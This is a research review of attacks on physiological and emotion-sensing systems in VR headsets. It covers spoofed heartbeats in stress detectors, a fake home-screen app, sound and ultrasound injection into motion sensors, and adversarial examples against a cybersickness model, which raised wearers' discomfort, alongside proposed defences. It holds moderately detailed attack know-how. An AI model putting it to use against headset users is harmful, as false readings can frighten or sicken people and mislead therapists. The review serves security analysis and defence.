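A search of preprints for attacks on stress detectors that use heart or skin signals found none, only papers that build such detectors, compare them or generate synthetic data for them. One search may have missed some, but the gap is striking because heart rate is as common as EEG in the VR systems that Lin and colleagues reviewed. The nearest result that Wu mentions is a 2020 study in *Nature Medicine*, which fooled deep-learning models that check ECGs for abnormal heart rhythms rather than stress.

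The usual dataset for stress is WESAD. According to *Generating Synthetic Health Sensor Data for Privacy-Preserving Wearable Stress Detection* (2024), it contains about 36 minutes of data from each of 15 people, who wore wrist and chest sensors while neutral, stressed or amused. About 30% of the data come from the stressed state, so a detector that always answered "not stressed" would be right about 70% of the time. *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection* (2026), a survey of detectors based on skin conductance, includes one that scored 84.87% on this two-way choice, only about 15 percentage points above that baseline, and 69.89% when separating three states.

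A skin conductance detector gives an attacker far fewer inputs to change than an EEG detector does. One detector in the survey takes four readings a second over a 60-second window, or 240 numbers, while one second of EEG in SEED contains 12,400 (62 channels × 200 readings). Small changes to many inputs add up, as the FGSM example for the face showed, so fewer inputs make the attack harder. Skin conductance also changes slowly, and many of the detectors filter out fast changes. A successful perturbation would probably have to be a slow rise and fall that looked like real sweating, not the faint noise that works on pictures and EEG.

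Heart signals may be more fragile, depending on what the software computes from them. Average heart rate is fairly sturdy. In a minute with 75 beats, one false beat raises it to 76. Many stress detectors also use heart rate variability, which tends to fall under stress. A common measure is the root mean square of the differences between successive intervals:

RMSSD = √( average of (Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ)² )

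where Rᵢ is the time between beat i and the next beat. Suppose that the intervals are about 0.8 seconds and typically differ from their neighbours by 0.03 seconds, so that RMSSD is 30 milliseconds. A single false beat in the middle of an interval splits it into two of 0.4 seconds. That creates two differences of about 0.4 seconds, and RMSSD for the whole minute jumps to about 72 milliseconds. A tense person could then look relaxed because of one spurious pulse.

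Careful software would discard a 0.4-second interval between heartbeats if the intervals around it were 0.8 seconds, because loose sensors cause the same error. An attacker could instead shift many beats by a few hundredths of a second each, which would be harder to spot but would require control of the signal for the whole minute.

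## Attacks on a running headset and the cybersickness experiment

Most of the attacks described so far alter existing recordings. To affect someone wearing a headset, an attacker has to get a false signal into the system during the session. They could use malicious software on the headset, interfere with the connection to a model on a server, or disturb a sensor from outside. Researchers have shown that malicious software and sensor interference work on commercial headsets, though not against an emotion recogniser. The closest experiment measured how wearers felt as a result of an attack on a model that estimates cybersickness, the mixture of nausea, dizziness, headache and eye strain that some people feel in VR.

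### Malicious software

In *Inception Attacks*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) took over Meta Quest headsets with an app that imitates the headset's home screen. The attack depends on developer mode, a setting that many owners switch on for extra features. In this mode, a computer on the same Wi-Fi network can send commands to the headset without a password once the wearer approves a request. The attacker installs a copy of the wearer's home environment and apps, along with a background script. When the wearer leaves an app, the script blocks the return to the real home screen and opens the copy. The wearer's voice, movements and typing then go through the attacker's app, which can record or alter them before passing them on.

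The attack deceived 26 of the 27 participants in the main user study. Even after the researchers explained it, half of the participants could not recall anything unusual. The rest remembered small glitches but had attributed them to ordinary VR performance problems.

An app like this could alter a voice before it reached an emotion recogniser. But the attacker already controls the scene, so a false reading would be useful mainly when it goes somewhere they can't reach, such as a therapist's screen in another room.

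Attackers can also compromise a single app. *Is It Real?* (2026), a study of mixed reality (virtual objects placed in a view of the real room), assumes that they do this through a malicious software library, the app's servers or a flaw in the platform. The app keeps the permissions the user gave it. If these include face tracking, a malicious library could probably read the same face-tracking values as the rest of the app and change them before they reach the recogniser. The attacker in *Is It Real?* can also draw anything in the scene, so changing these values would be useful mainly because it leaves less evidence. A developer who investigated would find a recognition error, and recognisers often make errors without being attacked.

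Unity has warned of a flaw that might allow this, CVE-2025-59489, in apps built with version 2017.1 or later of its game engine. According to The Record's *Android and Windows gamers worldwide potentially affected by bug in Unity*, a malicious file could take over the permissions granted to a game and use them to run commands. Unity says it knows of nobody who has exploited the flaw, and that Meta has blocked it on Horizon OS, the Quest's operating system.

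### The connection to a server

Some designs send sensor data to a server because the model is too large or too slow to run on the headset. Kundu, Denton and colleagues (2025), who ran the cybersickness experiment, list several ways to intercept such a connection in *Securing Virtual Reality Experiences*. One is an "evil twin", a fake Wi-Fi access point that looks like a familiar one. Another is phishing, in which the attacker tricks someone into installing a program. The researchers tried none of these methods and instead assumed that the attacker already had access to both the headset's software and the server.

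Their system sends the model's answer as a web request to the software that adjusts the scene. If that request isn't encrypted, an attacker on the network could change "high" to "none" without altering the sensor data. An attacker needs an adversarial example only when they can alter the data going to the model but not the answer coming back. Encryption would defeat most fake access points, but not malicious software on the headset, which can change the data before the headset encrypts it.

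### Sound and magnets

Sensor injection needs no access to software. The attacks in this section mainly target the motion sensors, and they use sound or magnetic fields instead of the radio signals used against EEG equipment.

A headset tracks its position by combining images from its outward-facing cameras with readings from an accelerometer and a gyroscope. The accelerometer contains a tiny mass on springs. Sound at the mass's natural frequency shakes it, so the chip records movement that never happened. The gyroscope, which measures rotation, has the same weakness at a higher frequency.

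The vibration is much faster than the rate at which the headset takes readings, which turns out to help the attacker. If the true acceleration is s and the sensor takes Fₛ readings a second, a tone of frequency F changes reading k to

ŝₖ = sₖ + A cos(2πkF/Fₛ + φ)

where A is the strength of the vibration and φ is its phase. If F is an exact multiple of Fₛ, the wave completes a whole number of cycles between readings, so the cosine always equals cos φ. The sensor then reports a constant false acceleration of A cos φ. A frequency close to a multiple produces a slow false oscillation.

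Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Siren Song*, tested how sound affects the motion sensors in a Microsoft HoloLens 2, a mixed-reality headset. They placed a portable speaker 5 to 10 centimetres away and played tones between 2 and 30 kHz at 85 decibels. The accelerometer responded most strongly at 2.05 to 2.65 kHz, which people can hear, and the gyroscope at about 17.7 kHz. They then put the headset on a remote-controlled toy car and played a 2.6 kHz tone while the car drove forward. In more than 90% of trials, the headset lost track of its position and reset it to the starting point, an effect they call "snapback".

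Snapback had already appeared in simulations with ORB-SLAM3, a widely used open-source tracking program. It occurred when data from the motion sensors conflicted so strongly with data from the cameras that the program lost its position and started again from zero. In another open-source system, which has no such reset, the estimated position drifted without limit.

On the HoloLens, snapback disrupted several demonstration apps. A virtual racing car kept returning to the start, and a virtual wall that should have stayed in place moved with the headset and blocked the view. The tone had to be at least about half the speaker's maximum volume. The researchers judged that a rock song played through the same speaker largely hid the tone, and the attack still worked. They report no effect when the headset was still, although in another of their demonstrations a virtual keyboard drifts in front of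 a stationary user. Nobody wore the headset in any of these tests, and the researchers could not move the position estimate to a chosen location.

In *False Reality*, Jiang and colleagues used ultrasound, which people can't hear, and a more powerful laboratory set-up. A steady tone makes the false rotation swing back and forth, so most of it cancels out. To prevent this, they faded the tone from loud to silent. If the false rotation has frequency f and starts at strength ω₀, a fade lasting many cycles leaves an error of about ω₀/(2πf) in the headset's direction, so strong, slow oscillations cause the largest errors. On a Quest 2, the attack made the estimated position slide backwards at about 0.25 metres a second. It worked from up to 2.2 metres away at the best angle, but only up to 1 metre away from directly below.

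The attack disrupted position tracking in 19 of 20 trials on one Quest 2 headset, 18 of 20 on another Quest 2 with a different software version, 16 of 20 on a Pico 4 Pro, and 15 of 20 on a Quest 3. Ultrasound aimed at a hand controller displaced the avatar's hand in 70 of 80 trials on the same four devices.

The Quest 3 result is surprising because Huang and colleagues found no clear response when they played their range of tones to that model. They suspected its casing or sensor position protected it. The difference may instead come from the equipment, since a portable music speaker is not built to produce strong ultrasound.

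Jiang and colleagues also tested the effects on people in 15 trials. Participants walked quickly towards a virtual target near the edge of the headset's safety boundary, which normally warns wearers before they hit something. The attack had shifted the boundary along with the position estimate, and participants walked an average of 0.6 metres beyond the real boundary. A separate test suggests that few people would notice. When software slowed ten volunteers' virtual movement to 80% of their real speed, only one reported anything wrong. At a normal walking speed of 1.35 metres a second, a backward slide of 0.25 metres a second is a slowdown of about 19%, close to the 20% in that test.

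In a third attack, an electromagnetic coil near the headset disturbed the sensor that measures the distance between the two displays. This made the picture shake, and 15 wearers rated their dizziness at an average of 1.67 on a scale from 0 to 3. The study includes no rating without the attack, so some of the dizziness may have come from wearing the headset. For safety, participants wore shielding such as earmuffs, goggles and a suit that blocks electromagnetic fields, which may also have made them expect something unusual.

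The researchers tried a cheap warning device, a vibrating motor that responds to the headset's motion sensor, so buzzing while the wearer is standing still means something is wrong. In a test with five volunteers, the average score for noticing attacks rose from 1.8 to 3.2 out of 4, while their rating of immersion fell from 2.8 to 2.6. The researchers had received no reply from the manufacturers to their reports when they submitted the paper.

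Neither study attacked an emotion recogniser, but a recogniser that relies on movement would receive the same false data. Kulishova and Sylantiev's recogniser uses the mean speed of the head and hands and the distance between them. A false slide of 0.25 metres a second would make someone sitting still appear to be moving constantly, and a displaced controller would change the distance between hand and head. Either change might alter the emotion label. Choosing the new label would be much harder, because the attacker would have to predict how both the tracking software and the recogniser would respond.

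### Which changes to movement matter most

Kraiem and Davoust (2026), in *Vulnerability of machine learning models for gender recognition in Virtual Reality*, tested more than 100 ways of altering VR movement data. They used public datasets and several types of model that infer gender from signals such as head motion, hand paths and gaze. Coordinated changes to a person's overall style of movement, or to the consistency of the measurements, impaired the models most, while small, local noise had little effect.

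This differs from typical adversarial examples, in which tiny changes to many pixels add up, probably because the models work from summary features of each recording. Disturbing a few readings hardly affects an average over thousands, but making every movement 10% larger raises the average speed by 10%. However, the noise in these tests was probably not computed from a model's gradient, so an attacker with white-box access might still mount an effective attack with small changes.

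The results should apply, at least roughly, to emotion recognisers that use similar features. Unlike emotion, however, gender doesn't change during a session. A gender model can therefore rely on body measurements such as height and arm length, while an emotion recogniser has to rely on how movement changes from one minute to the next. Altering the scale of the measurements may thus do less harm to an emotion reading, particularly if the software first subtracts the wearer's normal values.

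### A model that estimates cybersickness

Kundu and colleagues built an adaptive loop in which the model estimates cybersickness instead of emotion. The model receives eye- and head-tracking data, including pupil diameter, eyelid openness, gaze direction and head orientation. It uses 90 successive readings to classify sickness as none, low, medium or high.

The software changes nothing if the sickness level is "none". For low sickness, it blurs parts of the scene that the wearer is not looking at. For medium sickness, it blurs the picture more generally to reduce visible motion, which contributes to nausea. For high sickness, it narrows the field of view by blocking the edges. The stronger measures are unpleasant, since a narrow view feels like looking through a tunnel, so applying them to someone who feels fine is also a failure.

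The main training dataset, Simulation 2021, came from 27 people who tried five virtual scenes, including a roller coaster and a sea voyage. The researchers left out its heart and skin signals because recording them requires extra sensors. They also used a second dataset, Gameplay, from 35 people who played a racing game and a flight game. Gameplay is less useful for judging a sensor attack because some of its inputs are facts about the player, such as whether they wear glasses, which a false sensor reading could not change.

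They trained three kinds of network: an LSTM, a CNN-LSTM, and a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler variant of the LSTM. On Simulation 2021, the LSTM was correct 91% of the time and the other two 90%. They do not report whether the training and test data came from different people. If the same people were in both, the models would probably be less accurate for a new wearer.

### Attacks on the cybersickness model

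The researchers attacked the models with FGSM, PGD and C&W. They limited FGSM and PGD to changes of ε = 0.1, and ran PGD for 20 steps and C&W for up to 1,000. The table shows the percentage of Simulation 2021 samples that the LSTM still classified correctly. The last two columns show the results of transfer attacks, which were crafted on the other two models and then used against the LSTM.

| Attack | Computed on the LSTM | Computed on the CNN-LSTM | Computed on the GRU |
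|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| FGSM | 52 | 89 | 80 |
| PGD | 28 | 48 | 42 |
| C&W | 16 | 39 | 37 |

When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, both PGD and C&W made it nearly useless, since guessing among four equally common levels would score 25%. Results for the other two networks were similar. On the Gameplay data, C&W reduced the LSTM's accuracy from 93% to 20%.

An attacker without access to the LSTM could still seriously reduce its accuracy with PGD or C&W, but FGSM perturbations made for the CNN-LSTM hardly reduced it. Perturbations made for the LSTM left the other two models with 79% to 84% accuracy under FGSM, 61% to 64% under PGD and 47% to 49% under C&W. (The paper's text gives the table's 37% as the drop in accuracy, but it is the accuracy that remained. The drop was 54 percentage points.) All three models were trained on the same dataset, so a real attacker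 with different data would probably do worse.

These accuracies count all mistakes equally, though some mistakes affect the wearer more than others. If the model mistakes high sickness for medium, the wearer gets a blurred picture instead of a narrower view. If it mistakes high for none, the wearer gets no help. Kundu and colleagues don't report how often each of these errors occurred.

### How large the changes were

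The researchers' own measurements make it hard to believe their claim that the changes to the data are mostly imperceptible to the naked eye. The correlation between the original and altered data would be 1 if the two rose and fell exactly in step and about 0 if they were unrelated. On Simulation 2021, it was 0.26 for FGSM, 0.24 for PGD and 0.17 for C&W. On Gameplay, it was 0.21, 0.15 and 0.13.

If a perturbation is unrelated to the signal, the correlation r depends on the variance of the perturbation, v, and the variance of the signal, σ²:

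r = 1 / √(1 + v/σ²)

A correlation of 0.26 then means the perturbation's variance is about 14 times the signal's, and 0.13 means it is about 58 times. FGSM could change each value by no more than 0.1, so the perturbation's variance was at most 0.01 and the signal's standard deviation would have to be about 0.03 or less. In that case, the readings hardly varied, and a jump of 0.1 would stand out. The researchers may have calculated the correlation differently, but the paper doesn't explain their method.

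The transfer results also suggest that the perturbations were large. C&W looks for the smallest perturbation that works on one model, so its adversarial examples often fail on other models, but they transferred better than FGSM's in every test on Simulation 2021.

The wearer never sees the tracking data, so the size of the changes matters mainly for whether automatic checks detect them. According to Kundu and colleagues, the altered values often stay within the sensors' normal range, so a check for impossible values might miss them. A check for abrupt changes in the readings might work better.

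### Detecting the attack from the model's explanations

The researchers' defence looks for attacks in the reasons behind the model's answer. It uses SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. SHAP is based on Shapley values from game theory, which were designed to share a payment fairly among players who earned it together. The contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

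Here n is the number of inputs, S is any group of inputs that leaves out input i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the group. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their real values and the rest have typical values. The formula is a weighted average of how much the output changes when input i is added to each possible group.

In an invented example, a model uses only pupil size and head rotation. With typical values for both, it gives a 20% probability of high sickness. The probability is 60% with the real pupil size alone, 30% with the real head rotation alone and 90% with both. Adding pupil size raises the probability by 40 points if it comes first and by 60 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 50 points. Head rotation raises it by 10 or 30, so its contribution is 20. Together they account for the full rise from 20% to 90%. Real models have so many inputs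 that the software has to approximate these averages.

On ordinary data, the LSTM relied mostly on eye measurements, such as the position of the left eye and how far the right eye was open. After the C&W attack, head rotation and the distance at which the two eyes converge became the most influential. Kundu and colleagues collected SHAP values for ordinary and attacked samples, then trained other models to tell the two apart. The best was XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

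The detector was 90% accurate on Simulation 2021 and 94% on Gameplay when the sickness model was the CNN-LSTM. The paper repeats these figures in its introduction and conclusion, but the headset test used the LSTM, for which the detector was 87% and 92% accurate.

The researchers trained and tested the detector on the same three attacks, FGSM, PGD and C&W. They acknowledge that it might miss attacks that were not in its training data. They also did not test it against an attacker who knows about it and looks for perturbations that keep the SHAP values looking normal.

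Even 87% is low for a system that runs continuously. If the model makes one estimate a second and the detector wrongly flags 13% of ordinary samples, a ten-minute session without any attack would produce 78 false alarms. If an attack lasted two of the ten minutes, the detector would correctly flag about 104 attacked samples and wrongly flag about 62 ordinary ones, so more than a third of its alarms would be false.

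It is also unclear how the defence restores the right response. When the detector flags a sample, the system discards it and passes on only samples that seem normal. This removes the false reading but doesn't reveal the true level of sickness. During a continuous attack, every sample is false, so the system would pass on only false samples that the detector had missed. The defence could still help if the scene kept its last correct setting or if the attack left some samples unaltered, but the paper does not explain which happened.

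### Thirty people on a virtual roller coaster

For the user test, 30 volunteers aged 22 to 38 wore an HTC Vive Pro Eye headset and rode a virtual roller coaster for up to ten minutes. Every 30 seconds, a recorded voice asked them to rate their discomfort from 0 to 10. Each person took three rides, one with no attack, one with an attack, and one with the attack and the detector. The order varied between participants, and they could rest as long as they liked between rides. The sickness estimate and the comfort measures were active on all three rides.

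The attacker had full knowledge of the LSTM. The attack began one minute into the ride and lasted two minutes. In one example from the paper, the model's prediction of cybersickness changed from high to none at 150 seconds, so the software took no action for someone who needed help.

| Ride | Mean discomfort (0 to 10) | Standard deviation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.89 | 1.98 | 1.475 to 2.305 |
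| Attack | 4.89 | 2.58 | 4.260 to 5.535 |
| Attack with detector | 1.91 | 2.06 | 1.389 to 2.391 |

The paper's text gives an interval of 2.12 to 2.69 for the attack, which cannot be right because it does not contain the mean.

A rise of three points on a ten-point scale is large. The difference was statistically significant between the attack ride and each of the other two rides, but not between the ride without an attack and the ride with the detector. One participant reported severe discomfort and left the simulation during the attack, although the paper says elsewhere that no one reported or showed severe discomfort.

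The statistical tests make the result look more certain than it is. The researchers compared the rides with a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences between paired ratings and adds up the ranks. With 30 pairs, the ranks run from 1 to 30, so their sum can't exceed 465. The paper reports 475 for one comparison, so the test must have included more than 30 pairs. The researchers seem to have treated several ratings from the same person as if they came from different people, which makes the p-values too small. The difference is large enough that it would probably still be significant in a stricter analysis.

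The timing is harder to explain, because only about four of the 20 ratings in a full ride fall within the two-minute attack. If the other 16 had averaged 1.89, those four would have needed to average about 17 to bring the overall mean to 4.89, and the scale stops at 10. Perhaps people stayed ill long after the attack ended, which is plausible for nausea. They may also have stopped early, or the mean may cover only part of the ride. Minute-by-minute ratings would help, since lasting sickness after a two-minute attack would be a more serious finding than the average suggests.

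It is also unclear which attack the participants experienced, because the paper lists FGSM, PGD and C&W for the headset test without specifying when each was used. The LSTM takes 1.8 milliseconds to make an estimate, so 20 steps of PGD would be fast enough for a live attack. 1,000 steps of C&W would take at least 1.8 seconds for each set of readings, which is probably too slow unless the attacker delayed the data or reused an earlier perturbation.

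The study did not include an attack-free ride with the comfort measures switched off, which would have shown how sick people became without any help. The three extra points could therefore come from losing useful measures, from unwanted blur and narrowing, or from both. One participant noticed measures switching on when he did not feel sick, so unwanted changes played at least some part.

Expectations may also have influenced the ratings. The headset displayed a message when the detector found an attack, so participants knew when the system was protecting them, and people who feel protected may report less discomfort. About 93% of users agreed with favourable statements about the detector, such as that it improved their experience, but they had seen the same alerts. A fairer test would have hidden the alerts or shown them on all three rides.

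The experiment still covers more of the adaptive loop than any other attack described so far. Kundu and colleagues altered the sensor data, the model made a wrong prediction, the software changed the scene, and the wearers reported how they felt. An emotion recogniser in a headset could use the same eye and head data, and there is no obvious reason it would be harder to fool.

The effect on the wearer is less likely to carry over to emotion-adaptive systems. Cybersickness is a physical reaction to a mismatch between the motion people see and the motion they feel. A virtual roller coaster creates that mismatch by itself, so disabling the comfort measures is enough to make some people feel ill. A scene in an emotion-adaptive system may not be upsetting by itself, in which case a false reading would do harm only if the system responded by adding something unpleasant.

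## What a false emotion reading could do to the user

Nobody appears to have fooled an emotion recogniser in a running headset and then asked the wearer how they felt. The rise in discomfort that Kundu and colleagues measured came from an attack on a cybersickness model. Estimating the effect of a false emotion reading therefore means combining the rules by which existing systems respond to a reading with psychology experiments that gave people false information about their own bodies or altered how their faces appeared to one another.

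### Games that respond to fear

*Fear as a Biofeedback Game Mechanic in Virtual Reality* (Houzangbe, Christmann and colleagues, 2018) describes a horror game that gets harder as the player's heart rate rises. The player spends a night in one room of a manor and has to keep away a creature attracted by noise, mostly by closing doors and a music box that keep opening. A wristband measures the player's heart rate, and the software compares it with a resting average taken from a two-and-a-half-minute recording before the game.

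| Beats per minute above the resting average | What the game changes |
|---|---|
| 15 | The fire gives less light, and the doors and music box open more often |
| 20 | The player hears a faint heartbeat |
| 30 | The heartbeat becomes faster and louder |
| 40 | The field of view shrinks, sometimes to complete darkness |

The game reverses these changes when the player's heart slows down. The researchers tested it on 32 people with VR experience, who played with and without the heart-rate rules. Those who started with the rules survived for 131 seconds on average, compared with 181 seconds for those who started without them. The researchers had told the first group that fear would make the game harder, which may have unsettled them and caused part of the difference. Nineteen players tried to control their heart rate, and 12 succeeded.

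A false reading of 40 beats above the average would darken the view of a calm player. As in the cycling study described earlier, the rules contain no trained model, so an attacker would have to falsify the wristband's data. Tampering with the recording made before the game would be enough. If the altered recording put the resting average 15 beats too low, the game would treat a resting player as frightened from the first minute.

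The false reading an attacker would need depends on the game. HeartFortress, the game described at the start, gets easier when the player seems tense, so an attacker who wanted to frighten its players would have to make them seem calm. In the manor, the same false reading would make the game easier.

In *This VR empathy game could be the start of something much creepier*, Vargas (2026) writes that the 2026 VR game *Rekindle* uses face tracking to turn the player's emotions into gameplay, and that the same idea could spread to therapy and safety systems. A false reading in such a game is like a button press the player never made, and the story might take a turn they did not choose. However, a player who knows that the game is watching their face has some chance of noticing that it has responded to the wrong expression.

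In an entertainment game, the harm is fairly limited. The designers have already decided how frightening the worst scene can be, and the player can take off the headset, as Houzangbe and colleagues told their participants they could. These limits offer less protection to a child, someone with a heart condition (the researchers screened for heart problems) or a player who assumes that feeling terrible is part of the game.

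### How an error grows or fades

The clearest danger is a loop that reads a frightened person as calm and responds by making the scene more frightening. Suppose that a game tries to keep the player's heart rate 20 beats a minute above rest. On each turn, the software compares the reading r with this target and changes the scene enough to move the player's real heart rate h by half the difference:

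hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + ½ (20 − rₖ)

The numbers in this example are invented. h and r are in beats per minute above the resting heart rate, and k counts the turns. The player starts at 30, already more frightened than the designers intended. With accurate readings, the software would make the scene gentler, and the player's heart rate would fall to 25, then 22.5, and continue towards 20. The table shows the effects of three attacks that all begin by reporting 10 instead of 30. Each cell gives the real value, with the reading in brackets.

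| Turn | Reading always 20 too low | Reading stuck at 10 | Reading 20 too low, accurate from turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 (10) | 30 (10) | 30 (10) |
| 2 | 35 (15) | 35 (10) | 35 (15) |
| 3 | 37.5 (17.5) | 40 (10) | 37.5 (37.5) |
| 4 | 38.8 (18.8) | 45 (10) | 28.8 (28.8) |
| 5 | 39.4 (19.4) | 50 (10) | 24.4 (24.4) |

In the first attack, the player's fear rises and then levels off. The false reading still changes with the real heart rate, so it eventually reaches the target and the software stops intensifying the scene. The player's fear ends up at 40, which is the target plus the amount by which the reading understates the fear.

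The stuck reading is much worse because nothing the player's body does can change it. The software adds another five beats' worth of fear on every turn, and the gap between the reading and the player's true state keeps growing. The escalation would end only when the software reached its most extreme scene or the player quit. An attack that forces a recogniser to output "calm" for every input would have this effect, and so would a frozen sensor.

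In the third case, the loop repairs the damage once the readings are accurate again. An untargeted attack might also do little lasting harm here, because readings that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low would push the scene in both directions.

The manor game amplifies fear, so it needs a different calculation. Houzangbe and colleagues call its loop negative because it penalises fear, but an engineer would call it positive feedback, since a faster heart produces a scene that is likely to speed the heart up further. Suppose that every extra beat in the reading makes the next scene frightening enough to add p real beats. If p is 0.5, a single false reading of 20 adds 10 real beats on the next turn, then 5, then 2.5, and the fright dies away. If the attacker keeps adding 20 to the reading, the real rise approaches

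h = 20p / (1 − p) = 20

and the game sees 40, the level beyond which it begins to take away the player's sight. If p were 1 or more, one false reading could start a rise that continued after the attack had ended.

Nobody has measured p. It is probably below 1 for most players, because otherwise ordinary moments of surprise would regularly have sent the game out of control. The real game also ignores any reading less than 15 beats per minute above the resting heart rate, so small errors would have no effect. In both kinds of loop, real fear doesn't follow these formulas exactly, because people get used to a scene and can remain shaken after it has ended.

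### What a false heartbeat does

The manor game also plays a heartbeat to the player. If the reading is false, the player hears false information about their own body. Psychologists have studied the effects of such false feedback since the 1960s.

In the original experiment, published by Stuart Valins in 1966, 60 male students looked at pictures of seminude women while listening to sounds that were supposedly their own heartbeats. The sounds were recordings that sped up, slowed down or stayed constant. A comparison group heard the same recordings but believed they were meaningless noise. According to *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2023), the students found pictures more attractive when the "heartbeat" sped up, and the sounds had less influence on the comparison group.

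Five later experiments in the same review also found higher ratings with an accelerating heartbeat than with a constant one. The effect of a slowing heartbeat was less consistent. Sun and colleagues give significance levels for these experiments but no effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how much the ratings changed.

The usual explanation is that people who think they hear their heart speed up look for a reason in the picture and persuade themselves they have found one. In *False physiological feedback and emotion*, Beck, Elliott and colleagues (1988) tested another possibility, that participants give the answers they think the experimenter wants. They found the effect even when the sounds lasted only five seconds, which earlier researchers had considered too short for such a search. They then tried 17 variations, some with tourist pictures or eyeblink feedback, and the effect appeared in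 many where the usual explanation should not have applied.

In *An examination of the roles played by meaning of feedback* (1981), participants rated pictures as more unpleasant when a pulsing sound accelerated, whether or not they believed it was their own heartbeat, but only if they paid attention to the sound. A loud, quickening pulse in VR might therefore influence players even if they know it is a sound effect.

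False reassurance has reduced fear or anxiety in some experiments but not in others. Valins and a colleague reported that people avoided snakes less after hearing a false heartbeat that suggested they were unafraid. *Cognitive desensitization and avoidance behavior* repeated the experiment with extra comparison groups and found no significant difference between the groups on any measure of fear. Vibrations reduced anxiety in two experiments on public speaking. In one, 52 people prepared a speech, and those who felt a pulse 20% slower than their resting heart rate were less anxious than those who felt nothing (p = 0.007). In the other, with 67 students, a steady pulse of 60 beats a minute led to less anxiety than either no pulse or the student's true heartbeat.

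Experiments on how people judge others' faces have found modest effects. In *Modulation of Emotional Appraisal by False Physiological Feedback during fMRI*, 11 participants rated neutral faces as more emotionally intense when the heartbeat feedback was false. The reported statistics imply a fairly large effect of about 0.7 standard deviations, but the estimate is very uncertain with so few participants.

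*Somatosensory false feedback biases emotional ratings through interoceptive embodiment* (Patchitt, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with usable ratings from 40 people. A device on the hand pulsed 20% faster or slower than the participant's heart for 20 seconds at a time, while the participant rated five faces from −4 to +4. On average, the pulse made no significant difference (p = 0.27). The researchers then looked within each block of five faces and found that, with the fast pulse, ratings of angry and frightened faces became more negative by about 0.21 points with each successive face, or roughly 0.85 points from the first face to the fifth.

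A pulse at the participant's own average heart rate lowered the ratings of happy faces just as quickly, by 0.22 points per face. This weakens the evidence for an effect that builds up with exposure, which would be worrying in a long VR session. Patchitt and colleagues attribute the drop in ratings to the pulse being too regular to match a real heart. The regressions also treat 1,600 ratings from 40 people as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

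VR does not seem to strengthen the effect of false heartbeats. In one experiment that Sun and colleagues reviewed, 19 people went on virtual safaris while hearing and feeling their heartbeat, either at its true rate or sped up or slowed down by 15% or 30%. Overall positive and negative feelings did not differ significantly between these conditions. Five individual emotions did, including nervousness and fear. The negative ones rose when the heartbeat was 15% faster, but apparently not when it was 30% faster. Because the experiment measured many emotions in few participants, some of these differences may be due to chance.

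If a false heartbeat can change the real one, a game that plays the heartbeat aloud could keep a false alarm going by itself. In *Influence of alexithymia severity in the healthy population*, Ikarashi, Otsuru and colleagues (2025) tested whether the real heartbeat changes, using 42 people in VR headsets. A virtual hand flashed red in time with a supposed heartbeat, which stayed at 60 beats a minute for one group and rose to 90 or 120 for the others. The false heartbeat had no overall effect on heart rate variability.

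The researchers emphasise that, in the 120-beat group, variability fell more in people whose thinking was more focused on external events (r = −0.69, p = 0.006). This focus is one of three scales in a questionnaire about difficulty in identifying and describing feelings. But the group had only 14 people, and the researchers tested 27 correlations. Chance alone would be expected to produce one or two with p < 0.05, and this one would not be significant after a standard correction for so many tests.

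Several other experiments in the review found no change in the real heartbeat. In one exception, 24 students who were afraid of dentists watched a film of dental treatment, and their hearts beat faster when the false heartbeat sped up than when it slowed down. A self-sustaining loop therefore seems unlikely in most players, but more plausible in someone who is already facing the thing they fear.

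FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists a request for a new replication of Valins's study. The requester found no replications since 2010 and suggested using VR.

### Exposure therapy

In exposure therapy, a person faces a feared situation in steps until the fear weakens. VR is convenient for this because a therapist can make a virtual building taller or a virtual spider larger. One research prototype takes users up in a virtual lift. A plate under the feet imitates the lift's vibration, and a display shows the user's height and breathing. The system also records physiological signals for the researchers that might be useful for measuring anxiety.

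In a system like this, a false breathing signal would misinform the user, and a false anxiety reading would misinform anyone who read the records. If a designer used the anxiety reading to set the height, misreading a frightened patient as calm, as in the worked example, would send the lift up when the patient needed it to stay where it was. The patient might flee, and the session could confirm their belief that heights are unbearable.

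If the software instead read a coping patient as terrified, it would keep the lift near the ground. This error is easier to overlook because nothing unpleasant would happen, but the patient would make no progress and might conclude that the therapy had failed.

An experiment by Telch and colleagues, reviewed by Sun and colleagues, shows that the accuracy of feedback can affect treatment. Fifty-four students with a fear of enclosed spaces spent six five-minute periods in a small chamber. Some heard tones that followed their real heart rate, some heard tones at a steady 90 beats a minute, and some heard no tones. Students who heard their real heart rate were less afraid afterwards than either of the other groups (p < 0.01), and more of them improved by a clinically meaningful amount.

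In that experiment, the false tones were no better than silence, and apparently no worse. An attacker who replaced a patient's true feedback with a steady pulse might therefore remove a benefit without causing new fear. A sudden false rise in heart rate could be more harmful. Palpitations are the most commonly reported symptom of panic attacks, and the "fear of fear" theory predicts that people with panic disorder are especially likely to become anxious when their heart rate appears to jump.

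A therapist in the room is the best protection against a false reading, because they can see a patient gripping the chair and ask how they feel. *Integrating Biosignals Measurement in Virtual Reality Environments for Anxiety Detection* lists several quick ways for people to rate their own emotions, including a set of cartoon figures and a slider. This protection is weaker when the patient practises alone at home, or when a remote therapist sees only a graph of the estimated fear.

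*Beyond the Headset* (Anjum and Mahmud, 2026) surveyed 65 papers on security and privacy in virtual, augmented and mixed reality that could apply to healthcare. It notes that few studies have run security experiments in a clinical setting, so most of the risks it describes are inferred from other uses of the technology.

### Training for police and rescue teams

In a VR training exercise reported in 2026, eleven Canadian police officers practiced calming a person in a mental health crisis. Each officer met a virtual person with symptoms of early psychosis. Sensors in a mask under the headset recorded electrical activity from the facial muscles, and another device recorded signals such as skin conductance. The encounter could end in escalation or de-escalation, depending on how the officer interacted with the virtual person.

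This system only recorded emotion. The virtual person responded to what the officer did, and the researchers analysed the sensor data separately. Officers' facial muscles reacted most strongly when the officers reached the door. In the de-escalation scenario, those who drew their weapons tended to have more negative valence readings than the others. The study had 11 participants, so these patterns need further research.

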